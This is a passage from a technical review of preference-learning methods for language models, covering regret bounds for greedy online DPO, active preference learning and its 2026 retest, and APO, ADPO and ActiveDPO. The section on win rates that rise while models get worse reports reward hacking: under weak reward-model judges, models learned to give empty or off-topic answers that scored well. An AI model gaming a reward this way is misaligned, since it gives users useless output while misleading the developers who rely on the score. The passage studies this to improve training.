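A large β also makes the best policy easier to match. If the reference model writes A 1% of the time and A is worth 1 more than B, the best policy at β = 1 writes A only 2.7% of the time. A learner can match that policy exactly, with zero regret on the regularised objective, and still give the worse response to nearly every user. Ji and colleagues likewise warn that logarithmic regret on the regularised objective need not mean low regret on the reward itself.

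Proposition 2.1 is informative when β is below about a tenth of the reward range and the reference model rarely writes the best response. Xie and colleagues use the same bounded ratio in their analysis. However, they treat e^(1/β) as a trivial worst case for coverage and argue that a KL penalty alone doesn't produce exploration when β is small.

Many language-model experiments use β = 0.1 or less, where the greedy constant is at least 53 billion, so the logarithmic bound can't explain why plain online DPO often works well in them. A more likely explanation is that the reference model already writes good responses fairly often, or that the model learns about rare responses from labels on common ones.

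### What the simulations tested

Wu and colleagues tested greedy sampling on a small artificial problem with six possible responses. Random five-dimensional vectors represented prompts and responses, and a random matrix determined the rewards. For Bradley-Terry preferences, they compared greedy sampling with an optimistic method, using bonus weights of 0.3 and 0.5. For general preferences, they compared it with a method that drew several candidates from the current policy and used the winner of a small tournament as the second response.

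Over five repeats at β = 1, regret grew at a similar rate under all the methods. Greedy sampling ended with slightly more regret than the optimistic methods, as its larger constant would suggest. It also converged at β = 1/2 and 1/3. The simulations support the claim that optimism adds little when β is large and there are few responses to try. They did not test a small β or a language model, and they were not designed to make the best response hard to find.

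### Measuring only the top-ranked response

Logarithmic regret may still understate how quickly greedy methods learn what matters. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that regret on the regularised objective sets too demanding a test, because the learner has to get the probability of every response right. The alternative, *temperature-zero regret*, considers only the response with the highest fitted reward:

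regret = true reward of the best response − true reward of the top-ranked response

In the earlier example at β = 1, suppose the learner estimates A's advantage as 0.8 instead of 1. Its policy then produces A 2.2% of the time instead of 2.7%, so it still has regularised regret. But the learner still ranks A first, so its temperature-zero regret is zero.

Kang proves two results for this measure:

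| | Regularised regret | Temperature-zero regret |
|---|---|---|
| Online, total over T rounds | order log T | bounded, however large T is |
| Offline, labels needed for error ε | order 1/ε | order log(1/ε) |

Halving the error takes twice as many labels under the older offline bound, but a fixed number of extra labels under the new one, whatever the starting error.

The proof requires a *margin*, meaning that for every prompt and every reward function in the class, the best response beats all others by at least some fixed amount. The class must also be compact, which rules out rewards that grow without limit. Under these conditions, a reward function with any regret has at least a fixed minimum regret and predicts labels measurably worse than the true one. The chance that such a function fits the collected labels best falls exponentially with the number of labels, so the sum of these chances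 over all rounds is finite.

The result extends to online DPO, because fitting a reward function and fitting its best policy are the same problem when each is solved exactly. It does not cover the approximate training that developers do in practice.

The difficulty of finding rare responses is again hidden in the constants. In the online bound, both responses come from the current policy, and the number of rounds needed before the guarantee applies grows at least as fast as e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute value of the reward after subtracting its average under the reference model. With B = ½, that factor is 55 at β = 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ at β = 0.1.

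The offline bound has no such factor, because neither collecting data from the reference model nor ranking responses uses β. But the bound depends on how clearly comparisons between the reference model's responses separate good reward functions from bad ones. If that model generates the best response once in 268,000 attempts, the learner needs on the order of 134,000 labelled comparisons before one is likely to include it.

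The margin assumption is also strong for text. Changing one comma in the best response produces another of almost equal value, so the gap between the best and second-best responses may be close to zero. Kang replies that people can't reliably distinguish such small differences, and interprets the condition as applying to meaningfully different candidates. That reading is reasonable, but the theorem covers every response the reference model can write, including near-duplicates.

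Kang's simulations reuse the six-response problem, with a reference model that chooses uniformly. They use the 47th randomly generated problem, the first whose best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. Its smallest lead was 0.27 and its average lead was 1.9. In 50 online runs at each of β = 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the regret per round fell almost to zero before round 100.

In the offline setting, exponential decay fit the fall in regret better than decay proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of labels (R² of 0.875 against 0.656). These experiments illustrate the theory but don't fully test it, because the fitted class included a reward function that rates all responses equally, which violates the margin condition, and the reference model produced the best response one time in six.

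In practice, the analysis matters most to developers who use a reward model to choose among several sampled responses. They may be able to stop buying labels once the ranking of the top responses is stable, even if the trained policy's probabilities are still changing. Even with a perfect ranking, though, they can only choose among the responses they have sampled. The analysis matters less for a chatbot that samples a single response from the trained model, because the responses its users see are drawn from the whole distribution.

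## Active preference learning: choosing uncertain comparisons for DPO, and a retest against random choice

Greedy sampling sends the oracle every pair it generates, as do most methods that use exploration bonuses. Active preference learning (APL) uses a rule to choose which pairs the oracle judges. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) reported win rates 1 to 6 points higher than with randomly chosen pairs. A larger test in 2026 found no consistent gain over random choice, which often did better.

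### How APL chooses comparisons

The full version of APL repeats five steps until the label budget runs out:

1. Draw a large random set of prompts.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model, use them to estimate the prompt's *predictive entropy*, and keep the prompts with the highest entropy.
3. Generate two responses to each remaining prompt and compute the gap between their implicit rewards, the *margin*.
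4. Send the pairs with the largest margins to the oracle.
5. Add the labelled pairs to the dataset, reset the model to its starting weights, and train it with DPO on everything collected so far.

The two scores are:

entropy ≈ −(1/N) · Σ log π(yₙ|x), over N sampled responses

margin = | β log [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] |

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so choosing prompts by entropy also favours those that call for long answers.

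Suppose the pool contains three prompts, which ask for a capital city, a summary of a forum post and a short story. β is 0.2, as in the original experiments. For simplicity, both scores use the same two responses, A and B.

| | Capital city | Forum summary | Short story |
|---|---|---|---|
| log π of A and B | −1, −2 | −38, −42 | −90, −110 |
| log π_ref of A and B | −3, −1.5 | −43, −37 | −91, −110.5 |
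| Entropy estimate | 1.5 | 40 | 100 |
| Implicit rewards of A and B | 0.4, −0.1 | 1.0, −1.0 | 0.2, 0.1 |
| Margin | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Predicted chance that A wins | 62% | 88% | 52% |

If APL keeps two prompts and can get only one label, it drops the capital city prompt because its entropy is low. It then sends the forum summary pair to the oracle because its margin is large, although the model already assigns an 88% probability to one summary being better.

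### Why choose a pair the model is sure about?

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the simplest and most common active learning strategy as requesting labels for the examples whose predicted probability is nearest 50%. In a toy example from the survey, a classifier is 70% accurate when trained on 30 randomly chosen examples and 90% accurate when the 30 are chosen for their uncertainty.

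Muldrew and colleagues hope to find pairs on which the model is confidently wrong. DPO gives the labels for these pairs the most weight. If the oracle prefers summary B, the label corrects a serious mistake, and its weight is 0.88, the probability the model had given to A being preferred. For the two stories, the weight is about 0.5 whichever one the oracle prefers.

But if the oracle prefers summary A, the weight is only 0.12. If the model's 88% is accurate, the average weight is 0.21, less than half the average for the stories. A pair the model is confident about has the larger average weight only if the model is wrong on such pairs more than half the time, so the weights alone don't justify the rule.

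*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for policies that are log-linear in known features, the information in a DPO label is proportional to p(1 − p) times the square of the feature difference between the two responses, where p is the predicted probability that one response wins. Labels are therefore most informative for pairs whose outcome is uncertain and whose responses have very different features.

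If only one feature matters, the margin is proportional to the feature difference, so the information is proportional to p(1 − p) times the margin squared. This product is 0.42 for the summaries and 0.0025 for the stories. It rises until the margin reaches about 2.4, where the model is 92% sure, and then falls. Choosing large margins is therefore reasonable while most margins are still small.

This justification applies only to features the model has already learned to reward or penalise. If two responses differ in a way that past labels haven't covered, their margin is close to zero and APL is unlikely to choose them. APL therefore tends to refine what the model has already learned rather than find what it has missed, which is the purpose of exploration. The margin also doesn't show how well the labels support a preference, unlike disagreement within a reward ensemble.

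### Evidence on large and small gaps

Studies that select from existing preference data disagree about whether to choose pairs with large or small gaps, partly because they measure different gaps. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, chose the 10% of labelled pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. Across four datasets, models trained with DPO on these pairs scored 0.9 to 1.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than models trained on a random 10%.

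Qi and colleagues already had the labels and subtracted the loser's reward from the winner's. The smallest gaps in their ranking are negative, so they first choose the pairs on which the selecting model is most confidently wrong. APL's rule looks like the opposite but targets the same pairs. Because APL has to choose pairs before they are labelled, it also collects pairs on which the model is confidently right.

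Other work measures the gap with a separate reward model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compared pairs built from responses at different points in the reward range, and found that DPO usually worked best when the winner scored two standard deviations above the average and the loser two below. Pairs with small gaps did poorly. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to an oracle reward model and also found that large gaps gave better results, especially for smaller models. Training on the 20% of pairs with the largest gaps often matched training on all of them.

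These results are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues. The model can misrank a pair that has a clear winner, and such a pair should be especially useful. APL computes its margin from the model in training, so the margin does not measure how good the responses are or whether the model has ranked them correctly.

### The original experiments

Muldrew and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters continued the opening words of IMDB film reviews, and the oracle preferred positive, grammatical continuations. In the second, called TLDR, a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarised Reddit posts.

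GPT-4 supplied the labels and also judged the final models. Muldrew and colleagues chose it over the cheaper GPT-3.5 after asking each model to judge 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer both times for more than 90% of the pairs, while GPT-3.5 did so for only about 60%, close to the 50% expected from random answers.

Each round added 128 labels. For the margin rule alone, Muldrew and colleagues generated pairs for 4,000 IMDB prompts or 2,048 TLDR prompts and labelled the 128 with the largest margins. The table shows win rates averaged over nine repeats, measured against the starting model for IMDB and against human-written summaries for TLDR.

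| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy only | Margin only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| IMDB | 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| IMDB | 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| IMDB | 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| TLDR | 128 | 51 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| TLDR | 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| TLDR | 384 | 55 | 56 | 58 | 59 |
| TLDR | 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

The first 128 labels make no clear difference because every margin is zero before training, so the ranking is arbitrary. After that, the margin rule beats random choice by 2 to 6 points on IMDB and 1 to 4 on TLDR. The standard errors are mostly about 1 point or less, so the larger gains are unlikely to be noise.

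The combined rule reached 89% on IMDB with 512 labels, about a third fewer than the 768 that random choice used to reach 88%. Entropy alone did little, and adding it to the margin rule helped on IMDB but not consistently on TLDR. Muldrew and colleagues therefore recommend the margin rule on its own.

They also checked whether the margin rule selected the pairs it was meant to. It selected many pairs on which the model was confidently wrong, whereas the model's predictions on random pairs were spread fairly evenly from confidently wrong to confidently right. This supports their explanation, at least for small models that have seen only a few hundred labels.

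Resetting the model every round makes the comparison between rules cleaner, but it takes a lot of compute. Each round took 50 passes over the collected data for IMDB and 70 for TLDR. In a provisional test on IMDB, Muldrew and colleagues instead kept the current weights and took one gradient step on each new batch. The margin rule still clearly beat random choice over three repeats.

### The 2026 retest

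*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested APL's combined rule on four newer models with roughly 1.7 to 7 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, which covers general instruction following.

The oracles differed widely in quality. DeBERTa is a small, older reward model that Oh and colleagues included as a weak oracle. Skywork is a strong 8-billion-parameter reward model, and Beaver is a 7-billion-parameter reward model for safety. The other oracles were three sizes of GPT-5. Within each setting, random choice and APL used the same number of labels and training steps.

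The table gives 9 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Win rates are against the model before preference training. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Task, judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, APL | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, APL |
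|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.2 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 ± 1.3 | 96.7 ± 1.4 | −5.3 ± 1.5 | −2.1 ± 0.9 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9 ± 32.3 | 97.4 ± 0.4 | −12.4 ± 14.1 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9 ± 19.9 | 75.9 ± 20.2 | −9.6 ± 15.9 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5 ± 2.7 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | −1.6 ± 4.7 | −0.4 ± 0.2 |
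| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3 ± 1.3 | 64.3 ± 2.3 | +0.6 ± 0.7 | −0.6 ± 0.5 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 ± 0.1 | 49.0 ± 0.9 | +0.1 ± 0.1 | +0.1 ± 0.0 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7 ± 2.0 | 43.9 ± 34.1 | +1.1 ± 0.6 | −9.4 ± 18.9 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 53.0 ± 3.1 | 56.0 ± 10.5 | −9.6 ± 17.1 | −9.4 ± 16.8 |

Random choice has the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, and APL in the other 10. As a rough test of whether a gap is larger than noise, we can check whether it exceeds the sum of the two standard deviations. Random choice leads by that much in 10 combinations, and APL in none. Oh and colleagues conclude that APL offers little or no benefit, but their results suggest that it often lowered the win rate compared with random choice.

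With the three GPT-5 judges on UltraFeedback, random choice raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate to between 53% and 58%, while APL left it between 49% and 52%, about level with the model before preference training. The reason may be that the model already ranks more and more of the large-margin pairs correctly, so their labels barely change it. Counting how often the oracle disagreed with the model's prediction would test this.

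Oh and colleagues instead suggest that modern models have learned so much in pretraining that almost any pair of their responses is informative, and that preference training mostly adjusts style. This would explain why APL does no better than random choice, but not why it does worse. Their experiments also don't isolate the cause, because they include no weakly pretrained model for comparison.

### Gemma-2B and the runs that collapsed

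APL looks best with Gemma-2B on harmlessness. Random choice lowered the model's benchmark scores by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver as the judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa, while APL left them almost unchanged.

The large standard deviations suggest that a few runs account for these losses. With Beaver, for example, the figures are consistent with one run losing about 28 points and two losing almost nothing. Oh and colleagues also attribute the losses to individual runs that collapsed, and suggest that APL's filtering may stabilise fragile models.

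The results on the other tasks support this idea less. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average under both rules. On the same task with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under APL and gained 1.1 under random choice. The standard deviation exceeds 10 points in six combinations for random choice and three for APL. If each reflects one collapsed run, 6 of 81 runs collapsed under random choice and 3 of 81 under APL, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

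### Win rates that rise while the model gets worse

The retest also shows that a high win rate can hide serious damage. In one run, Gemma-2B trained with Beaver as the judge of harmlessness. Oh and colleagues tracked its responses to 16 prompts:

| Training step | Average length, characters | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | not given |
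| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | not given |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | not given |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | above 70% |

An empty response is harmless, and the reward model scored it above the original model's answers in more than 70% of comparisons. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B learned to write text unrelated to the prompt. For example, when asked what naphthalene does, it replied that an election had not been rigged. With the same judge and random choice, Qwen3-1.7B reached a 97.9% win rate but lost 5.3 points on the benchmarks.

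The judge seems to matter more here than the selection rule. In the six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, average benchmark scores never fell by more than 0.1 points under either rule. However, Oh and colleagues list a learning rate one fifth as high for GPT-5 judges, which may also have helped.

Even without a collapse, which rule does better can depend on the measure. On harmlessness with GPT-5-mini as judge, random choice had higher win rates but APL had slightly better benchmark scores for all three models tested.

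The original APL experiments measured only win rates, judged by the same GPT-4 that had supplied the labels. GPT-4 was told to consider grammar and consistency for reviews and coverage of the main points for summaries, so it would probably have penalised empty or irrelevant text, but the experiments would not have detected a subtler loss of general ability.

### The cost of choosing

One cycle of collecting labels and updating the model took 20.2 times as long with APL as with random choice (181 seconds compared with 9). APL has to generate and score many responses that the oracle never labels. In the original TLDR experiments, the combined rule started with 8,192 prompts per round and sampled eight responses to each to estimate entropy. Adding the pairs for the margin rule brings the total to about 70,000 responses for 128 labels, or 544 per label, compared with 32 per label for the margin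 rule alone.

Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the price of the oracle's labels. If the GPU costs $10 an hour, the extra 172 seconds per cycle cost about 48 cents. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, so APL would pay for itself by saving one per cycle. If a language model labels the comparisons for less than a cent each, APL would have to save about 50 per cycle. APL did not save any comparisons in the retest.

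Generating responses for only a small subset of the candidate prompts could reduce the overhead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, and report that it cuts computation threefold without making training less effective.

### How far the retest applies

The retest differs from the original experiments in several ways that could explain the conflicting results:

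- **Number of labels.** The original runs stopped at 512 or 768 labels. The retest's settings imply about 10,000 per run. On IMDB, APL's lead over random choice had already shrunk from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 at 768 with the margin rule, so the retest may have missed an early advantage. That would not explain why APL ended up behind.
- **Training.** Muldrew and colleagues reset the model each round and retrained it on all the data. Oh and colleagues kept updating the same model and trained only a small set of added weights. The original authors' provisional test without resets still favoured the margin rule, so resetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.
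- **Tasks.** Positive film reviews have essentially one quality to learn, which suits a rule that refines what the model already rewards. Helpfulness and general instruction following involve many qualities, and the margin rule may neglect those the model has not yet learned.
- **Selection rule.** Oh and colleagues tested only the combination of entropy and margin, although Muldrew and colleagues had recommended the margin alone.

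No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. The retest also used no models larger than 7 billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues don't settle whether the result holds for models ten or more times larger. Still, the retest covers models two to nine times the size of the original ones, three broader tasks and six judges, so it is better evidence of what APL would do for a developer today.

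The retest is much weaker evidence about selection rules that work differently. Kveton and colleagues use APL's margin rule as a baseline for methods that have a statistical guarantee and also seek out differences that past comparisons haven't covered. The SEA paper compared its Thompson sampling system with APL, but *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tested a newer system against online DPO, SEA and COPO instead.

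## APO, ADPO and ActiveDPO: choosing comparisons with a statistical guarantee

APL's margin measures how strongly a model favours one response, but not how much evidence supports that preference. APO, ADPO and ActiveDPO come from a statistical theory in which the learner tracks what past comparisons have tested and requests labels where they have tested little. For all three, the version that runs on a language model differs from the version with the proof, and the difference is largest for ADPO.

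### The information matrix

Most of this theory assumes a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers that describe the response, often taken from inside a frozen language model, and θ is an unknown list of weights. The chance that one response beats another then depends only on their feature difference, z = φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂). To decide which pairs to label, a selection rule can use the same two quantities as DEPO, the *information matrix* V and the uncertainty b about a new pair:

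b = √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z), where V = λI + sum of zzᵀ over past comparisons

Suppose responses have two features, detail and warmth, and λ is 1. The oracle has labelled nine pairs, and in each pair the responses were equally warm but one was more detailed by one unit. V is then diagonal, with entries 10 for detail and 1 for warmth. The weights that remain plausible form an ellipse, and a new label divides its area by √(1 + b²).

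| Candidate pair | z (detail, warmth) | b | Reduction in area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differs in detail only | (1, 0) | 0.32 | 5% |
| Differs slightly in both | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.21 | 2% |
| Differs in both, mainly warmth | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.82 | 23% |
| Differs in warmth only | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 29% |

The best choice is the pair that differs only in warmth. APL would probably not select it, because the pair's margin stays close to zero until the labelled data includes comparisons that test warmth.

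V gives every past comparison equal weight, however informative its label is. A more exact matrix, H, multiplies each one by p(1 − p), the factor Kveton and colleagues found for DPO labels, which gives one-sided comparisons less weight. This weighting applies only to past comparisons, so a new pair with an obvious winner can have a large b even though its label would reveal little.

### Active exploration of prompts

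Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, concentrate on choosing the prompt. Their algorithm, AE-Borda, estimates each response's *Borda score*, which is its chance of beating a random response to the same prompt, along with an upper and a lower limit on that score. In each round it does the following:

1. For each prompt, take the highest upper limit of any response and subtract the highest lower limit of any response. Pick the prompt with the largest result.
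2. Pick the response to that prompt with the highest upper limit.
3. Compare it with a response chosen at random.

AE-Borda ignores uncertainty that couldn't change which response to use. Suppose the limits for two responses to one prompt are 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.5. The second range is wide, but that response can't be the best, so the prompt scores only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. A prompt whose responses have limits of 0.3 to 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so AE-Borda chooses it first.

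For linear rewards, the shortfall on the worst prompt after T labels is guaranteed to be at most of order L · d · log T / √T. L converts differences in Borda score back into differences in reward, and it can grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The proof also assumes that the Borda scores, like the rewards, are well-behaved functions of the same features. Like SE-POPO's assumption of linear win probabilities, this is a strong condition under the Bradley-Terry model, and Mehta and colleagues checked it only numerically, on simulated reward functions.

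The language-model version, AE-Borda-DPO, draws the opponent from the starting model instead of choosing it at random, because a random string of text would lose every comparison. It estimates the limits using *dropout*, which means switching off random parts of the network several times and measuring how much the response's probability varies. The algorithm scores a large batch of prompts, sends the highest-scoring ones to the oracle and trains with DPO. The dropout limits are not guaranteed to contain the true score. The theorem also concerns a final policy that picks the response with the highest lower limit, whereas AE-Borda-DPO returns the trained model.

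The experiments used GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B on four datasets, with GPT-4o-mini as the oracle and GPT-4o as the judge. The only baseline was DPO on randomly chosen prompts. Mehta and colleagues report that selection can improve performance by more than 13%, mostly late in training, but they call the results somewhat noisy because they could not run many repeats. One dataset used quiz questions, where a correct answer was preferred to abstaining and abstaining was preferred to a wrong answer. Models trained with selection abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong, although abstentions were rare under both methods.

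### APO and the case against random prompts

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that choosing prompts at random can fail. Its example has N prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The feature difference between the two is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are α · (½, √3/2), so the better response has a reward α/2 higher on every prompt.

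A learner that draws far fewer than N prompts will probably miss the unusual one. If the better response also wins every comparison, the best-fitting weights of the permitted length are (α, 0). These weights rank responses to the ordinary prompts correctly but predict a gap of −α/2 on the unusual prompt, so the learner picks the worse response there. The proof sets α to 2 · log(N − 1), so this happens with probability at least 1 − 2T/N after T labels. With 100,000 prompts and 1,000 labels, the probability is at least 98%, and the shortfall on the unusual prompt is 11.5.

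However, this result measures the shortfall on the single worst prompt. Averaged over all 100,000 prompts, the shortfall is about 0.0001, so random choice does almost perfectly by the measure most developers use. The example matters mainly when mistakes on rare prompts are very serious.

Active preference optimisation (APO) uses H to compute b for every pair of responses to every prompt. It labels the pair with the highest value, refits the weights and repeats. In the example, it would reach the unusual prompt by its second label, because after one ordinary comparison that prompt is the most uncertain.

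Under the Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards, and with weights of length at most S, the worst-prompt shortfall of APO is of order

S^1.5 · d · √(κ / T)

ignoring logarithms. Here κ is the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the win-probability curve, and it reaches about 150 when reward gaps go up to 5. The number of labels needed for a given shortfall is proportional to κ. Das and colleagues calculate that the shortfall in the bound from Mehta and colleagues is proportional to κ itself instead of its square root, which makes the label count proportional to κ², or about 22,600. They also remove the condition on Borda scores. Their bound still grows exponentially with the reward range, and they believe the √κ is unavoidable when the shortfall is measured in reward. SE-POPO's bound avoids such a factor only because of its assumption about win probabilities.

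The practical version replaces H with V, which takes less computation to update, and picks its pairs in batches from a fixed pool. It then uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model with the resulting reward model. According to Das and colleagues, using V doesn't affect the guarantee. Picking pairs in batches can waste labels, though, because V stays the same until the batch is complete. If the pool contained 50 near-copies of the pair that differs only in warmth, APO could send all 50 to the oracle, even though the first label would reduce b from 1 to 0.71.

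In the first experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier labelled a pool of 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on 250 pairs chosen by APO ranked unseen pairs more accurately than one trained on 2,000 random pairs. The advantage was smaller after PPO. The language model trained with 500 of APO's labels beat the one trained with 2,000 random labels in 60% of comparisons.

The second experiment used Gemma-2B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the true reward. APO again won 60% of comparisons, with 2,000 labels for each method. Das and colleagues built the pool so that the choice of which pairs to label would matter. The reward gap was smaller than 1 in 56% of its pairs, compared with about 43% of pairs in the data they drew from. The abstract mentions an advantage over existing methods, but both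 experiments compare APO only with random choice.

### ADPO: asking only when uncertain

A learner can also decide, as each comparison arrives, whether to request a label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) analyses an algorithm called APPO that does this. For each new prompt, APPO draws one response at random and finds the response with the best optimistic estimate against it. If b for this pair is at most a threshold Γ, APPO shows the pair without requesting a label and leaves its policy unchanged. Otherwise, it replaces the optimistic response with one drawn from its current policy, requests a label and updates its policy.

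The number of labels stays finite however long APPO runs. Each label on a pair with b above Γ shrinks the set of plausible weights by at least a fixed proportion, so eventually no pair exceeds the threshold. For linear rewards, with Γ set in proportion to Δ/√d, the theorem gives

total regret: order d² / Δ

total labels: order d² / Δ²

Δ is the smallest reward gap, over all prompts, between the best response and any worse response. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the label bound is 10,000 before constants and logarithms, and with Δ = 0.01 it is 1,000,000. For text, Δ may be close to zero, like the margin in Kang's analysis. The learner must also know Δ in advance or search for a suitable value. The proof sets Γ in proportion to the smallest slope of the win-probability curve, and this choice multiplies the label bound by κ².

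The practical method, ADPO, keeps the threshold but replaces nearly everything else, and it uses no information matrix. It measures confidence with APL's margin but uses it in the opposite way, requesting a label when the margin is *below* Γ. (The printed formula has the inequality reversed, but only this reading fits both the explanation and the results.) When the margin is larger, ADPO trains on the model's own prediction as the label, called a *pseudo-label*. Ji and colleagues state that their analysis of APPO can't be applied directly to ADPO.

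The ADPO experiments started with Zephyr-7B-SFT and about 62,000 existing preference pairs. The threshold Γ was 1.5, so ADPO obtained a label unless the model gave one response at least an 82% chance of winning. The table shows the average score on six academic benchmarks and the individual scores on the two with the largest changes.

| Training | Labels | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
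| Starting model | 0 | 40.36 | 27.90 | 57.29 |
| DPO, partway through | 35,700 | 41.41 | 30.17 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all data | 62,000 | 41.88 | 29.72 | 58.66 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.5 | 32,000 | 45.52 | 28.51 | 59.01 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.0 | 16,000 | 48.41 | 20.39 | 58.12 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels, Γ = 1.0 | 40,000 | 41.62 | 28.73 | 58.44 |

ADPO scores 0.35 points higher than DPO with about half the labels, and Ji and colleagues conclude that selection makes labelling more efficient. The table gives several reasons to doubt this. Plain DPO had nearly reached its final average after 35,700 labels, so stopping there would have saved almost half the labels without any selection. ADPO's lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, its average is 0.3 points below DPO's.

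Without pseudo-labels, ADPO used more labels than the partly trained DPO model and scored lower. Any benefit therefore comes from training on the model's own predictions rather than from choosing which pairs to label. At Γ = 1.0, ADPO requested 16,000 labels with pseudo-labels and 40,000 without them, probably because training a model on its own predictions widens its margins and makes it look more certain. The model from the 16,000-label run scored well below the starting model on GSM8K.

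### ActiveDPO: using the model's own gradients

APO's features come from a fixed encoder and its rewards are linear, while the language model in training is neither fixed nor linear. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), Lin, Verma and colleagues replace the features with gradients. The gradient ∇r(x, y) lists how much the implicit reward of a response would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. ActiveDPO labels the pair with the largest value of

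√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

and V sums ggᵀ over past comparisons. If the reward were linear, its gradient would be φ and this rule would match APO's practical one. A high score means that a label would push the model's weights in a direction that earlier labels haven't covered.

The theory bounds the error in the estimated reward gap by a constant times this score, plus a term ε. It doesn't bound regret or the number of labels. It assumes a wide enough fully connected network, bounded rewards, and training that keeps the weights near their starting values. Ignoring logarithms, ε is inversely proportional to the sixth root of the width, so halving it takes a network 64 times as wide. Language models are transformers, not fully connected networks, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that extending the proof to them requires a result about how trained transformers behave at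 large width that nobody has proved in general.

A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so the practical version takes several shortcuts:

- It computes gradients only for a small set of added weights (LoRA), about 1 to 2% of the model's size.
- It compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles and distances between gradients.
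- It scales every gradient to length 1, because otherwise the length of a response would influence its score. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the unscaled rule favours short or long responses.
- It updates V after every choice within a batch, which avoids APO's problem with near-copies.

Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO on Reddit summaries and long-form question answering with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. In each round, the model generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and ActiveDPO selected 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labelling. It therefore required 60 responses per label, and a gradient for each response. Models trained with ActiveDPO generally earned higher average rewards than those trained with random selection, APO or APL, though on one task with Llama-2 the lead had disappeared by the last round. APL did well on Gemma but worse than random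 selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model, as it improves, already ranks most large-margin pairs correctly, which may also have happened in the 2026 retest.

The comparison with APO doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rules. Lin and colleagues implemented APO in its original form, which doesn't generate new responses as the model improves, while ActiveDPO chose from new responses every round. APO's weaker results could therefore come from using older responses rather than from its linear rewards. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the final models, and it was a DeBERTa model, like the weak oracle that models learned to exploit in the retest.

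A separate experiment supports choosing data to suit the model being trained. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One dataset gave the highest win rate for one version and the lowest for the other. A fixed encoder would choose the same pairs for both versions, although they evidently needed different data.

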